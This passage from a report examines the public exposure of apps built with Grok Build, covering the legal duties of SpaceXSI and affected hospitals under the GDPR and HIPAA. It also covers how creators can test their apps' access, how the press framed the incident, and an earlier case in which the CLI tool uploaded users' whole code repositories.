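Users must also cover SpaceXSI's costs if someone else brings a claim over what the user put into Grok. The terms exempt European consumers, but define them as people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, which probably excludes a nurse who builds a roster for a ward. Read literally, the terms would let SpaceXSI ask the nurse to pay if a colleague on the roster sued the company, though a court might well refuse to enforce that.

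The terms bind only those who accepted them. A patient whose lab results appeared in an app never agreed to a liability cap, and a contract between SpaceXSI and a nurse can't remove the duties either of them has to the patient under data protection law. Businesses are covered by separate enterprise terms, so a hospital with its own subscription may have different rights.

The terms allow SpaceXSI to suspend all or part of the service to address security issues, and allow its staff to review users' content when investigating security incidents. SpaceXSI could have relied on these clauses to search for sensitive apps and close them.

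### Whether SpaceXSI is a controller under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the EU and to foreign ones that offer services to people there. It assigns most duties to the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, rather than to the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. SpaceXSI is almost certainly the controller of creators' account details. It is less clear whether it is a controller or a processor of the data inside their apps, and several of its possible duties depend on which role it has.

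SpaceXSI could argue that it is only a processor, like a company that rents out web servers. It doesn't choose to collect a hospital's staff list, and it may not know the list is there.

SpaceXSI's own terms weaken the argument that it is a processor. They give it a permanent right to use, modify and publish what users submit "for any purpose". A processor may use data only on the controller's instructions, and Article 28 treats a processor that decides its own purposes as a controller for that use. The terms don't show that SpaceXSI has exercised this right, though, and users can opt out of having their content train Grok's models. The processor argument would be stronger if SpaceXSI did nothing with a roster except host it.

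A December 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice also supports treating SpaceXSI as a controller. In *Russmedia*, someone had posted a fake advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and presenting her as offering sexual services. The court held that the site's operator was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, partly because its terms let it copy, distribute and modify the advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The court also required such operators to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them.

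SpaceXSI's terms are at least as broad. But a classifieds site presents advertisements to the public as part of its own service, while many creators used Grok Build to share something with a few colleagues. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers an app builder. If it does, SpaceXSI may have had to screen for health data before publishing anything, a much greater duty than sending an email afterwards.

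### Private by default

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. Its second paragraph prohibits default settings that make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention".

SpaceXSI's statement to journalists suggests the defence that creators intervene when they click through several steps to publish an app. However, the individual who must intervene is most naturally read as the person whose data it is, such as an intensive care patient, who did not click anything. The defence works better for creators who publish only their own details, although even they may not have understood that strangers could find the app's address.

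The company could also say that "Anyone with the link" doesn't make data accessible to an indefinite number of people, because only those with the link can open the app. Claroc's scan makes this hard to maintain, because the addresses were in searchable records and there was no fixed limit on how many people could search them.

SpaceXSI's best defence may be that Article 25 doesn't apply to it. The article binds controllers, and the GDPR's preamble only encourages product makers to consider data protection. If SpaceXSI is just the hospital's processor, the hospital is responsible for using a tool with an open default. If SpaceXSI is a controller, its preselected setting looks very difficult to defend.

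Regulators have punished public defaults before. In 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default. Those users could change the setting too, but TikTok was clearly the controller. The maximum fine for breaking Article 25 alone is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to failing to give the breach notices described below.

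### The 72-hour rule

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. A processor must notify the controller, not the authority, without undue delay.

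Article 34, which has a higher threshold, requires the controller to also tell the affected people if the breach is likely to cause a high risk to them. This notice has no fixed deadline in hours. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental and unauthorised disclosure, so a breach can happen without anyone breaking in. A hospital that unintentionally showed strangers its staff list has probably had one, even if every computer worked as designed. SpaceXSI might reasonably argue that its own servers suffered no breach because they let in only the visitors the access setting allowed, but that argument wouldn't help the hospital.

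If SpaceXSI was a controller and its staff read Claroc's first message when it arrived on Sunday 8 November, the 72-hour reporting period ended on Wednesday 11 November. That deadline would apply only to the apps in the message, and Claroc is known to have reported only staff-built apps individually. These contained mostly business material, and SpaceXSI could perhaps have concluded that the names of sales contacts posed too little risk to report. For the hospital records, the period would have started no later than 10 November if staff read Claroc's report that day and could confirm that the records were there.

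Slow communication inside a company can lead to a fine. In December 2020 the DPC fined Twitter, now X, €450,000 over a bug that had made some Android users' protected tweets public. Twitter's Irish company, the controller, reported the breach a day after its data protection officer heard about it. But its American parent, the processor, had recognised the problem several days earlier, and the DPC held that the Irish company should have known sooner.

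It isn't publicly known whether SpaceXSI notified an authority about the Grok apps. Authorities don't normally publish the notifications they receive, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence either way.

### The American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Health records come under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If someone gets access to patient data without permission, the provider must treat it as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. To judge that probability, it must consider how sensitive the data was, who got access to it, whether they viewed or acquired it, and how far it has reduced the risk.

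The provider must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the provider must also tell the federal health department within the same period. For smaller breaches, it can wait to tell the department until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. It must also tell the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state.

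If the 3,784 medical exams in IBTimes UK's headline came from an American clinic and belonged to at least 500 patients, the clinic would have to report the exposure to the health department by the earlier deadline. But HIPAA doesn't cover records that a company holds in its role as an employer. Many companies keep the results of fitness-for-work exams, and HIPAA can protect a result in the clinic's files but not the same result in the company's.

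The headline also mentions data about a Navy contractor. Defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report cyber incidents affecting certain controlled military information. It is unclear whether the app contained any such information, and a contractor's name or staff schedule wouldn't necessarily qualify.

HIPAA may apply to SpaceXSI even without a contract. The federal health department treats a cloud company that stores patient data for a health care provider as a "business associate", which must report breaches to the provider. A cloud company that discovers it is storing such data without the required agreement must either sign one or securely return or delete the data. It is less clear whether these rules apply when a nurse uploads a briefing from a personal account without the hospital's permission, because SpaceXSI isn't clearly working for the hospital in that case.

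Every state also has a breach law, usually covering narrower categories of data, such as a name combined with a social security number or bank details. California's also covers medical information and a username with its password, so the timesheet's 18 accounts could qualify if any belonged to Californians. Since January 2026, the law has required companies to notify residents within 30 days. A company that only stores the data must tell the data's owner immediately, but only if it reasonably believes an unauthorised person acquired the data. An open page alone may not be enough to support that belief.

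### An example: the hospital staff roster

Suppose an administrator at a hospital in Dublin uses a personal Grok account to turn a staff list into a shift planner. The list has the names, job titles and mobile numbers of 3,500 staff. The administrator leaves "Anyone with the link" selected and sends the app's address to the ward managers. Claroc finds the app and emails the hospital on Tuesday 10 November, and the hospital confirms the exposure that afternoon.

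The hospital is the controller because the administrator was doing the hospital's work with the hospital's data, even if nobody had approved the tool. It has until Friday afternoon to notify the DPC. It should first close the app or get the administrator to do so, but it must still report the earlier exposure. A list of 3,500 mobile numbers poses enough risk of scams that the hospital probably can't skip the report.

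The hospital may also have to tell its staff, depending on what else the app contained. Names and mobile numbers alone might not create a high risk. But if the planner recorded why people were absent, it would contain health data, and the hospital should tell staff promptly. The same applies if the app exposed passwords or the home address of someone hiding from a violent former partner.

SpaceXSI's duty is less clear. If it is the hospital's processor, it must tell the hospital about any breach it knows of, but it has no contract with the hospital and may have only the administrator's personal email address. If it and the hospital are both controllers, it may have to notify a regulator itself. In either case, it could give the hospital a log of who had opened the app. If only the ward managers and Claroc had opened it, and Claroc deleted what it had copied, the risk to staff would be much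 lower. If the log showed visits from unknown IP addresses in several countries, the hospital should assume that an outsider has the list.

If the hospital is in Ohio, however, it might have no legal duty to tell anyone. A staff roster is an employment record, so HIPAA doesn't apply, and names with mobile numbers don't normally trigger state breach laws. If the administrator had instead published an intensive care patient's briefing, the hospital would have to tell the patient unless it could show a low probability that the data was compromised.

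| What the app exposed | Who must tell whom | Latest date if the hospital learned of it on 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff roster, Dublin | Hospital tells the DPC | 13 November 2026 |
| Staff roster with health data, Dublin | Hospital also tells its staff | No fixed date, but without undue delay |
| Staff roster, Ohio | Probably nobody | None |
| One patient's briefing, Ohio | Hospital tells the patient | 9 January 2027 |
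| One patient's briefing, Ohio | Hospital tells the federal health department | 1 March 2027 |

Claroc has not named the hospital group, which has more than 3,500 employees, so outsiders can't tell which of these rules applied to it. They would also need to know what the roster contained, which kind of account the employee used and when the group learned about the app.

### What regulators have done

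A search on 5 December 2026 found no public statement or inquiry about Grok Build's open apps from US federal agencies, state attorneys general, legislators, the DPC or the UK's data protection regulator. Some may have contacted SpaceXSI privately.

The DPC was dealing with another Grok product at the time. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, published on 17 November, reports that X had trained AI models on information about other people gathered through Grok Bot, an AI agent on X. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and POLITICO reported that X had confirmed suspending the practice. The case did not involve publicly accessible apps, but it shows that the DPC can get a company to change a practice by asking, without first completing a formal inquiry.

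The DPC's large inquiry into X is also separate. It concerns sexualised images made with Grok and, according to Januschewsky, opened in February 2026, more than five months before the app builder came out. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal over those images to January, when users discovered that Grok could make them from ordinary photographs of real people posted online. The DPC would need to extend that inquiry or open another to examine the builder's default setting.

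It isn't certain that Ireland's regulator would take the lead. Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its main EU establishment, which for X is Ireland. SpaceXSI's terms choose Irish law and Irish courts for European users, but those terms don't determine which regulator leads. The company that signs the contract is based in Texas. Its legal representative under the EU's Digital Services Act is in Estonia, but appointing a representative doesn't count as having an establishment.

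If none of SpaceXSI's EU affiliates qualifies as its main establishment, the data protection authority in any affected country could investigate it directly. SpaceXSI might then have to report a breach separately in each country where affected people live. A German regulator could take up a German hospital's complaint without waiting for the Irish regulator.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about privacy. It could ask whether "Anyone with the link" misled creators about who could open their apps. State attorneys general have similar powers, and the Texas attorney general is an obvious candidate to use them because SpaceXSI has its main office in the state.

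The affected organisations may disclose more than SpaceXSI. The US health department publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 people or more, but an American healthcare provider that learned about its app from Claroc on 10 November has until 9 January 2027 to report a breach of that size. The absence of a Grok app from the list in early December is therefore only weak evidence that no patient data was exposed.

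## What app creators can check for themselves

Creators may never hear from SpaceXSI or Claroc about an open app, but they can check in a few minutes whether strangers can load it. They need only a web browser for the basic check. If the app has its own sign-in, they also need a spare Google or X account that hasn't been invited to the app.

If the app holds patient records, passwords or similar data, the creator should take a screenshot of its access setting, switch the setting to "Only you", and then do the other checks. The screenshot can show that the app used to be open, which a test from outside can't do once the app is closed.

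### Checking an app from the outside

| Step | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| List the published apps and their data | The creator knows what each app holds and who needs it | A forgotten app, or real records in something made as a trial |
| Set the access | Internal apps are on "Only you" or "Invited users" | An internal app is on "Anyone with the link" |
| Unpublish what nobody needs | The address no longer loads the app | The app still loads |
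| Open each internal app while signed out | A refusal, such as error 401 | The app's own page appears |
| Request the data directly while signed out | A refusal, or a reply with no records | Records come back |
| Search the code the browser receives | No personal details or passwords | Anything a stranger shouldn't read |

Grok builds each app inside a chat, so a creator who has lost track can look through old conversations. The list should cover both what the creator typed and any data the app pulls in from elsewhere. For example, an app that began with records for five invented customers may now hold records for 500 real ones.

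The "Only you" setting suits an app that nobody else uses, and "Invited users" suits one for a team. Claroc found that setting an app to "Only you" or unpublishing it blocks strangers. A creator who uses their own domain for an app should test that address as well as the one on grok.me.

Popular AI recommends doing the signed-out test in a private browser window, which doesn't use the sign-ins from ordinary windows. The creator should close any other private windows first, because private windows often share sign-ins.

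A sign-in form may appear because SpaceXSI's servers refused the visitor or because the app loaded and showed its own form. In the second case, the visitor's browser already has some of the app's code. Creators can tell which happened from the first request in the network panel of the browser's developer tools, where code 401 means the server refused the visitor and 200 means it sent the page. Claroc's scan probably counted apps with their own sign-in forms as open, since their first page would have loaded.

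Many apps fetch their records from a database through separate requests, so the data can be exposed even when the page is private. To check, the creator can sign in to the app, reload it with the browser's network panel open, and look for a request whose reply contains records. They can then copy that request's address into a private window. If the records appear there, anyone who has the address can read them.

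A refusal is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the data is protected. Some databases require a key as well as the address, and if the app's code contains the key, a stranger who loaded the app could have copied it. A creator who can't check this should ask a programmer or keep real records out of the app.

### Why a sign-in button isn't enough

Claroc built its two test apps to see what protection Grok would add on its own.

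The first app was a contact list, which Grok built with a database but no sign-in. According to The Hacker News, Claroc's team could create an entry without signing in, using a private window, and the entry then showed up for whoever opened the app next. In a real contact list, a scammer could add their own phone number under a fake supplier's name. Checking only whether strangers can read an app would miss this problem, since a creator might be happy for anyone to read a list of suppliers.

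Creators can repeat this test on their own apps by adding an obviously fake entry while signed out and looking for it on another device. The second device matters because some apps store entries only in the visitor's browser, where nobody else can see them.

The second app was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok did add sign-in buttons, "Continue with Google" and "Continue with X". These provided authentication, which means checking who a visitor is, but the app also needed authorization, which is checking what that visitor is allowed to see or change. Google can confirm that an account belongs to the person using it, but not that the person is on the sales team, so the app has to check that itself.

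Grok's code made the check useless by doing things in the wrong order:

| | Grok's code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google confirms the visitor's account | Google confirms the visitor's account |
| 2 | The app adds the account to the team | The app looks for the account on the existing team list |
| 3 | The app checks whether the account is on the team, and it always is | If the account isn't there, the app refuses it and adds nothing |
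| 4 | The app opens the customer records | If the account is there, the app allows what that member may do |

This is how Claroc's uninvited Google account got into the customer records.

The sales team would have had trouble noticing this fault, because all four members can sign in and work normally with either version. Only a test with an outsider's account would reveal it. Adding people when they first sign in is normal in an app open to anyone, such as a game with a high-score table, and Grok may have picked up the pattern from apps like that.

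Correcting the order doesn't remove outsiders who have already signed in. The faulty code put them on the team list, so they would pass the corrected check too. The creator should save a copy of the list, because a fifth name on a four-person team is good evidence that somebody else got in. The creator then has to delete anyone who doesn't belong, including the account used for testing, and must make sure all four real members are on the list, or the corrected code will lock them out.

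The server has to check that a person is authorized each time they ask to read, edit or delete a record. Hiding the delete button from outsiders doesn't help much, because someone with some technical knowledge can send the same request without it. Popular AI likewise says that authorization has to cover the underlying data as well as the screen.

A refusal under "Invited users" doesn't show that the app's own code is sound, because SpaceXSI should turn outsiders away before that code runs. To test the code, the creator can make a copy of the app with invented data, publish the copy with link access and sign in from the spare account. They could ask Grok to repair any fault, but they should repeat the test afterwards, since Grok wrote the faulty version.

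Other builders' apps have had weak sign-ins too. ProPakistani's *Thousands of AI-Made Apps are Leaking Personal Data Online* (2026) describes research by the Israeli security firm Red Access on apps made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Anyone with the address could open many of them, and others required only a basic email sign-in.

### What closing an app cannot undo

Closing an app keeps out new visitors but doesn't recover anything that earlier visitors copied. Search engines and web archives may also have saved its pages. Creators can look for these copies by searching for the app's address and a distinctive phrase from its contents, then ask the search engine or archive to remove them. Most accept such requests.

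Grok Build's own features may have created some copies of an app. SpaceXAI's August announcement introduced Remix, which lets other people make their own version of a published app. If the app's code contained names or passwords, a remixed version may contain them too, and closing the original probably won't close the remix. The announcement also introduced an export to the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, so deleting a password from the current file leaves it in the history.

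SpaceXSI may also keep the material from which Grok built the app. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, records an addition to its security FAQ on 28 July. In it, the company explained how it retains Build mode chats and sessions so that people can return to an app later, and said that Private Chats weren't available in Build mode. A creator who pasted a staff list into the chat should therefore check the conversation as well as the app.

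The owner of an exposed password can change it in a minute, which makes it useless to anyone who copied it. This isn't possible with any other kind of exposed data, such as a patient's laboratory values.

The order of repairs matters for an app like the timesheet. Its owner should close the app first, then take the 18 passwords out of the code, and only then replace them all. If the owner replaced them before repairing the code, the app could send the new passwords to the next visitor.

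The repaired app should check passwords on the server and store them only as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to turn back into the originals. Grok Build's Secrets feature is meant for the keys an app uses to reach outside services, not for users' passwords. If a key has been exposed, its owner has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

The 18 employees also need to know what happened, because only they know where else they used the same password. The owner should sign everyone out of the app, since someone who got in with an old password might still be signed in. An intruder could also have changed the recorded hours, so whoever runs the payroll should compare them with another record, such as a shift plan.

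### Finding apps that staff have made

An employer can't check an app it doesn't know about. Security firms call employees' unauthorised use of AI tools "shadow AI". Red Access was researching it for customers when it found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items from four builders, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data.

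According to Cornelißen's summary, Claroc advises organisations to start by finding out which app builders their employees use. Asking them is the easiest way, and it works better if the employer promises not to punish anyone who comes forward. Otherwise, someone may delete an app along with the best evidence of what it exposed.

Claroc also suggests searching passive DNS for the builders' domains and opening the results in a private window. On grok.me, an organisation can search for its name, products and usual abbreviations, but these searches would miss apps with random-word names.

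An organisation can find some apps through its own records. Searching its email and chat for "grok.me" should find links that colleagues sent each other, whatever the app's name. If the organisation logs DNS lookups, the logs will show which grok.me addresses its computers visited. They will include apps unrelated to work, such as games, and miss apps that people used only at home or on their phones.

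Creators can also search for their apps on Google and other search engines, since Red Access found that these had indexed many of the apps. An app that doesn't appear in the results may still be discoverable through passive DNS.

Some of the results will be strangers' apps. Claroc loaded each app's first page once and didn't sign in, which is a sensible limit for anyone else checking them. Claroc also suggests testing the sign-in with an outside account and searching the code for names, email addresses and passwords. Those two checks are best kept to apps the organisation controls.

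The steps for restricting access to an app differ between builders. Under Replit's instructions, for example, the creator must unpublish an app, change who can open it, and then publish it again. An employee who changes the setting in Grok might reasonably expect the same step to work in other builders, so the organisation should repeat the signed-out test for each app.

### What to record

The organisation should write down when and how it learned of each open app, because a legal deadline may run from that moment. EU law requires controllers to document even breaches that they don't have to report.

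The record should give the app's address, who made it and from which account, its access setting, and when it was published and closed. It should also list the kinds of data the app held and how many people the data described. An organisation that deletes the app before working this out may not know whom to tell. One protected copy is enough, since sharing screenshots of patient records would expose them again.

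The organisation should ask SpaceXSI for the app's access logs at once, because companies often delete logs after a few weeks. It should keep the request and any reply. If Claroc reported the app, the organisation can also ask Claroc when it visited, what it saved and whether it has deleted the copy. The visit times would help distinguish Claroc's visits from others in the logs.

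## Reactions from customers and the press

As of 13 November, no affected organisation or creator appears to have commented publicly under its own name. The nearest thing to a customer reaction is a sentence in the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал's *Grok випадково відкрив доступ до внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI та тисяч користувачів* (2026), which reports that some companies quickly restricted access to their exposed material after hearing from Claroc but doesn't name or quote them.

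The press was much more vocal than customers. Outlets covered the story in at least six languages, often focusing more on the embarrassment to SpaceXSI than on the danger to patients and workers.

### What customers have done

Claroc started writing to organisations on 10 November, and the Ukrainian article appeared on the evening of 11 November. The companies that restricted access therefore did so within about two days, which suggests that an email can be enough to get an app closed.

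Organisations have good reasons to keep quiet. Claroc has withheld the names of the 30 it identified, so a hospital that issued a statement would be naming itself, and anyone who had copied an unlabelled staff list from its app would learn whose it was. An employee who built an app without permission has even less reason to speak up, and most of the people listed in the apps probably don't know the apps exist.

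Some of the affected organisations may not be SpaceXSI's customers, because an employee can make an app with a personal account. X's advertisers are more clearly customers, and the company's own staff exposed their business. Besides the eight advertising proposals, 24 Канал lists four active advertising accounts and two copies of an internal X document on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser. The coverage mentions no public complaint from an advertiser.

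The coverage also includes no reports of companies banning Grok Build or of lawsuits over the open apps. This is weak evidence that there were none, because employers usually announce such bans only to their staff. Three days is also little time to prepare a lawsuit, especially for people who must first learn that their data was in an app. A ban wouldn't close the apps that employees had already published.

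### Responses from researchers and SpaceXSI staff

Claroc's researchers are the only named security researchers who comment on the case in the detailed accounts. Most of the outside judgement comes from journalists and one consultant, Januschewsky.

None of these accounts includes a public reply from Musk or Palmer, whom Claroc had tagged on X. The company's statement to journalists was not attributed to any named person at SpaceXSI, at least in the versions that other outlets repeated.

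SpaceXSI could have warned many of the app builder's users with a post on X. Benji Taylor's July post announcing the builder had 696,000 views when Popular AI reproduced it. A second post from the same account, telling creators to check who could open their apps, would have taken a few minutes to write. Creators would then have had a warning from the company instead of from a security firm they had probably never heard of.

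### How the headlines told the story

The outlets disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the subheading of *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (2026) of the technology site TechRadar blamed "default options". The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *Grok Build svela dati riservati (anche quelli di SpaceXSI)*, blamed SpaceXSI's decision to put the random words in front of grok.me.

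The table compares ten headlines, with the foreign ones translated. The wording comes from each headline and its summary, if it has one. Cornelißen gives The Decoder's headline.

| Account | Date | Words for what happened | Whose data the headline names first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent, Engadget | 11 November | "Leaked", "a flaw" | SpaceXSI's |
| Fadilpašić, TechRadar | 11 November | "Leaking", "default options" | Nobody's in particular |
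| IBTimes UK | 11 November | "Exposed" | Medical patients' |
| The Decoder, Germany | 11 November | "Expose" | SpaceXSI's and X's |
| 24 Канал, Ukraine | 11 November | "Accidentally opened access", "vulnerability" | SpaceXSI's |
| Punto Informatico, Italy | 11 November | "Reveals" | Nobody's in particular |
| Cornelißen, Germany | 12 November | "Open without login", "a default setting" | Nobody's |
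| 凤凰网, China | 12 November | "Exposes", "data exposure risk" | SpaceXSI's |
| henry, China | 12 November | "Leaks", "serious permissions flaw" | SpaceXSI's |
| Radar Digital | 12 November | "Accessible without login" | Nobody's |

Five of the ten outlets mention SpaceXSI's own data first, and only IBTimes UK starts with medical data. Editors probably liked the company angle because far more readers have heard of Musk than of any hospital group, and a company embarrassed by its own product makes a better story than a careless administrator.

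The articles don't always follow the order of their headlines. 凤凰网's headline is about SpaceXSI putting its secrets online, but the text describes patients' test results, staff lists and firefighters' shifts before the 24 staff-built apps. Radar Digital also describes the intensive care records first. Cornelißen covers the staff-built apps before the hospital data.

The emphasis on SpaceXSI could mislead people who had read only that Grok leaked SpaceXSI's data. When they heard that SpaceXSI had taken the apps down, they might reasonably conclude that nothing was left to fix. They would be wrong because of the hospital roster and the timesheet passwords.

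One headline and one summary also overstate the findings. henry's headline says that pay and performance data from SpaceX and Tesla had been completely exposed, but the Tesla material was a scorecard from one service centre. Cornelißen's summary says that 95% of the web apps published with Grok were open, although Claroc could measure this only for the live apps it found. Radar Digital was more careful than most and warned that not all of the 35,578 open apps contained confidential data.

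### Leak, flaw or bad default

None of the ten headlines uses the word "hack", which would have been inaccurate because the open apps had no sign-in to get past. 24 Канал reports the researchers' point that nobody had broken into any accounts, and Januschewsky writes that the exposure took only a wrong default, not an attack.

"Leak" is harder to judge. It fairly describes a patient's laboratory values on a page that any stranger could load. But "a coding agent leaked data" suggests that the software sent files somewhere without being asked, as the separate command-line tool did in July. Punto Informatico adds to that confusion by identifying the product as the coding agent announced in mid-May. "Exposed" is more accurate because it means only that strangers could see the data, and it is still unknown whether anyone besides Claroc looked.

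"Flaw" and "vulnerability" cover several different problems. Security specialists normally use "vulnerability" for a weakness that lets someone do what a system is supposed to prevent. The sales-team app that Claroc built had one, because its sign-in failed to keep outsiders away from the customer records. An app set to "Anyone with the link" was different, because its server was correctly applying that setting when it let visitors in.

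The way SpaceXSI built the addresses could still count as a design flaw. David Singleton used that term in October when he announced the shutdown of sharing on Muse. Journalists are hardly exaggerating when they use the same term as someone speaking for a product with a similar problem.

24 Канал overstates the exposure when its summary describes outsiders opening private apps. Strangers could not open apps set to "Only you", even with the address. The article also reports that only one of the apps found required a password, but 1,993 had blocked Claroc's requests. The writer may have confused the full scan with a smaller group of apps that Claroc examined closely.

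Of the explanations offered, a "bad default" best fits Claroc's evidence on apps made by ordinary creators. But if SpaceXSI is right about the default setting for its employees, it can't explain why most of the staff-built apps were exposed.

Punto Informatico and 24 Канал explain the searchable addresses but not the preselected setting, so their readers could easily think that longer or better-hidden addresses would solve the problem. A reader who saw only TechRadar's line about default options might make a different mistake and assume that link sharing was safe for anyone who chose it deliberately.

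Blaming creators alone would be just as misleading. They chose to publish, and some clearly should have known better than to put passwords in an app, but leaving an app open was an easy mistake, and SpaceXSI's label made it easier. henry mocks people for putting passwords in an app but still finds it outrageous that Grok made the material public.

Radar Digital's "accessible without login" is probably the most accurate short description in the table, but it is a bit too mild, since it would also apply to almost every newspaper and shop on the web. A more useful headline would be "Strangers could open hospital records and passwords in apps published with Grok". It identifies the harm without claiming that anyone broke in or treating thousands of harmless games as a scandal.

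### Who carried the company's reply

Several accounts published on 12 and 13 November included SpaceXSI's defence of its publishing process. Popular AI took it from The Next Web and explained that Claroc agreed with part of it. Cornelißen and Januschewsky reported both the defence and Claroc's reply. Radar Digital mentioned the dispute directly under its headline.

凤凰网 put SpaceXSI's defence in bold near the end of its article. It left out Claroc's answer, but it had already described the preselected setting, so readers could still see the disagreement.

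Punto Informatico and the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал left out SpaceXSI's defence, so their readers wouldn't learn that creators had to go through several steps to publish. 24 Канал's section on the company's reaction covers only the initial silence, Claroc's post on X and the removal of the staff-built apps. According to Cornelißen, SpaceXSI had spoken to a journalist before Claroc's report came out, so the omission wasn't because the company had refused to comment.

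Both outlets probably worked from other articles, since Punto Informatico credits Ars Technica and 24 Канал credits Engadget. This is normal for a fast-moving technology story, but it means that many outlets could use the word "leak" without each deciding independently that it was the right word.

### A maker exposed by its own tool

Januschewsky, who advises small businesses on AI, draws the harshest conclusion from the staff-built apps. Januschewsky argues that if the maker of an AI tool can't protect its own sales documents, it clearly doesn't take data protection seriously, and no penetration test (a hired attempt to break in) is needed to show that. Januschewsky openly dislikes both Grok and Musk and sells advice on problems like this one, but the argument still deserves an answer.

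It claims that customers can't be expected to use Grok Build safely if the maker's own employees don't. It also claims that SpaceXSI doesn't care much about protecting data.

The obvious reply is that the employees made the same mistake as other users. A salesperson at SpaceXSI has no more reason than a nurse to know about passive DNS, and office workers can now publish software without involving anyone who does know. SOFX's *redaccess finds 5000 vibe coded apps leaking corporate and medical data* quotes Dor Zvi of the security firm Red Access making this point in May about apps from other builders. He warned that anyone in a company could generate an app, and that "this is not going through any development cycle or any security check".

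This reply defends the employees reasonably well, but it does more to support the first claim than to weaken it. If SpaceXSI's own employees misunderstand a sharing setting in the same way as its customers, the setting is probably confusing. SpaceXSI could also have done things that a hospital can't, such as disabling link sharing on its employees' work accounts or regularly searching its own servers for apps that staff had left open.

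Employees and customers may not have made the same mistake. If employees did start on "Only you", the customer's mistake would be easier to make, because employees had to change the setting to expose an app, while a customer with an account like Claroc's only had to leave it unchanged.

The number 24 may also overstate how widespread the problem was inside SpaceXSI and X. If each item that 24 Канал lists was a separate app, 14 of the 24 were advertising proposals, advertising accounts or brand safety documents. One small team in the habit of sharing its work this way could have made all 14. That would be weaker evidence of a company-wide problem than 24 unrelated employees making the same mistake, although somebody should still have noticed a team putting confidential proposals on open web pages.

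The second claim needs better evidence than the staff-built apps. Even careful companies have employees who share the wrong file, and the apps are no evidence of how well SpaceXSI protects its servers against a break-in. Januschewsky has a stronger point about what happened next, comparing SpaceXSI to someone who clears out their own cellar and leaves the neighbours to manage. Leaving a hospital's records open after reading about them in a security report is a decision, whereas an employee can publish a confidential document by accident.

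## How similar exposures were handled

SpaceXSI and Meta both responded more broadly to earlier exposures than SpaceXSI did in November. In July 2026, SpaceXSI stopped its coding tool from uploading users' code, apparently for everyone, within three days of a researcher's report. In October, Meta turned off all sharing on its AI agent Muse two days after Claroc published a report about it. But each company acted only once the problem was public, and neither is known to have written to the people affected.

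Januschewsky sees the open Grok apps as part of a years-long pattern in Musk's AI projects of publishing first and thinking about the consequences only once they cause public trouble. The July case fits this pattern fairly well. But Meta's response in October had the same weakness, so the problem isn't limited to Musk's companies.

### July 2026: the code uploads

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which holds its current files and a history of earlier versions. The Grok Build CLI has to send some of those files to the company's servers because the AI model runs there. The researcher known as cereblab checked what else the CLI sent.

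cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, describes recording the tool's internet traffic during a series of tests. In one, cereblab put a file with a unique marker in a repository and told Grok to reply "OK" without opening any files. The tool uploaded the entire repository anyway. cereblab rebuilt it from the recorded traffic and found the marker, along with the project's history. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

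Another test used a 12 GB repository of random files. Before cereblab stopped recording, the tool had sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, to the company's storage. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. When Grok read a file containing fake passwords, the tool also sent them unmasked.

These tests show that the uploads went far beyond what the model needed. In cereblab's comparison, reported by The Hacker News (2026), the rival tools Claude Code and Codex sent the files they opened but not the whole repository. Cereblab acknowledges that the tests don't show that the company trained AI models on the code or that its staff read it.

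Accounts differ on when cereblab published. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives 10 July, a Friday, while The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* gives Saturday. Both may be right, since a post made on Friday evening in America would be dated Saturday in Europe.

SpaceXSI later said that it stopped keeping users' coding data by default from Sunday 12 July. On Monday, cereblab ran the same version of the tool six more times and saw no storage uploads. The company's first action therefore came between one and three days after publication. cereblab's write-up doesn't mention a private report beforehand, although SpaceXSI knew that it had built an upload system.

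The company stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Another developer saw the same change on his account, but SpaceXSI did not confirm that it applied to everyone. The Hacker News reports that a later version of the tool still contained the upload code, so the company could have resumed the uploads as quietly as it had stopped them.

SpaceXSI replied on X that same Monday. It said it never stored code from business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, and that other users could run a command called /privacy to stop the company from keeping their data and delete what it already had. cereblab tested the command and found it did not limit what the tool sent. CyberInsider writes that the company didn't publicly address the controversy until it released the tool's code on Wednesday, but Axios quotes statements from both the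 company and Musk on Monday.

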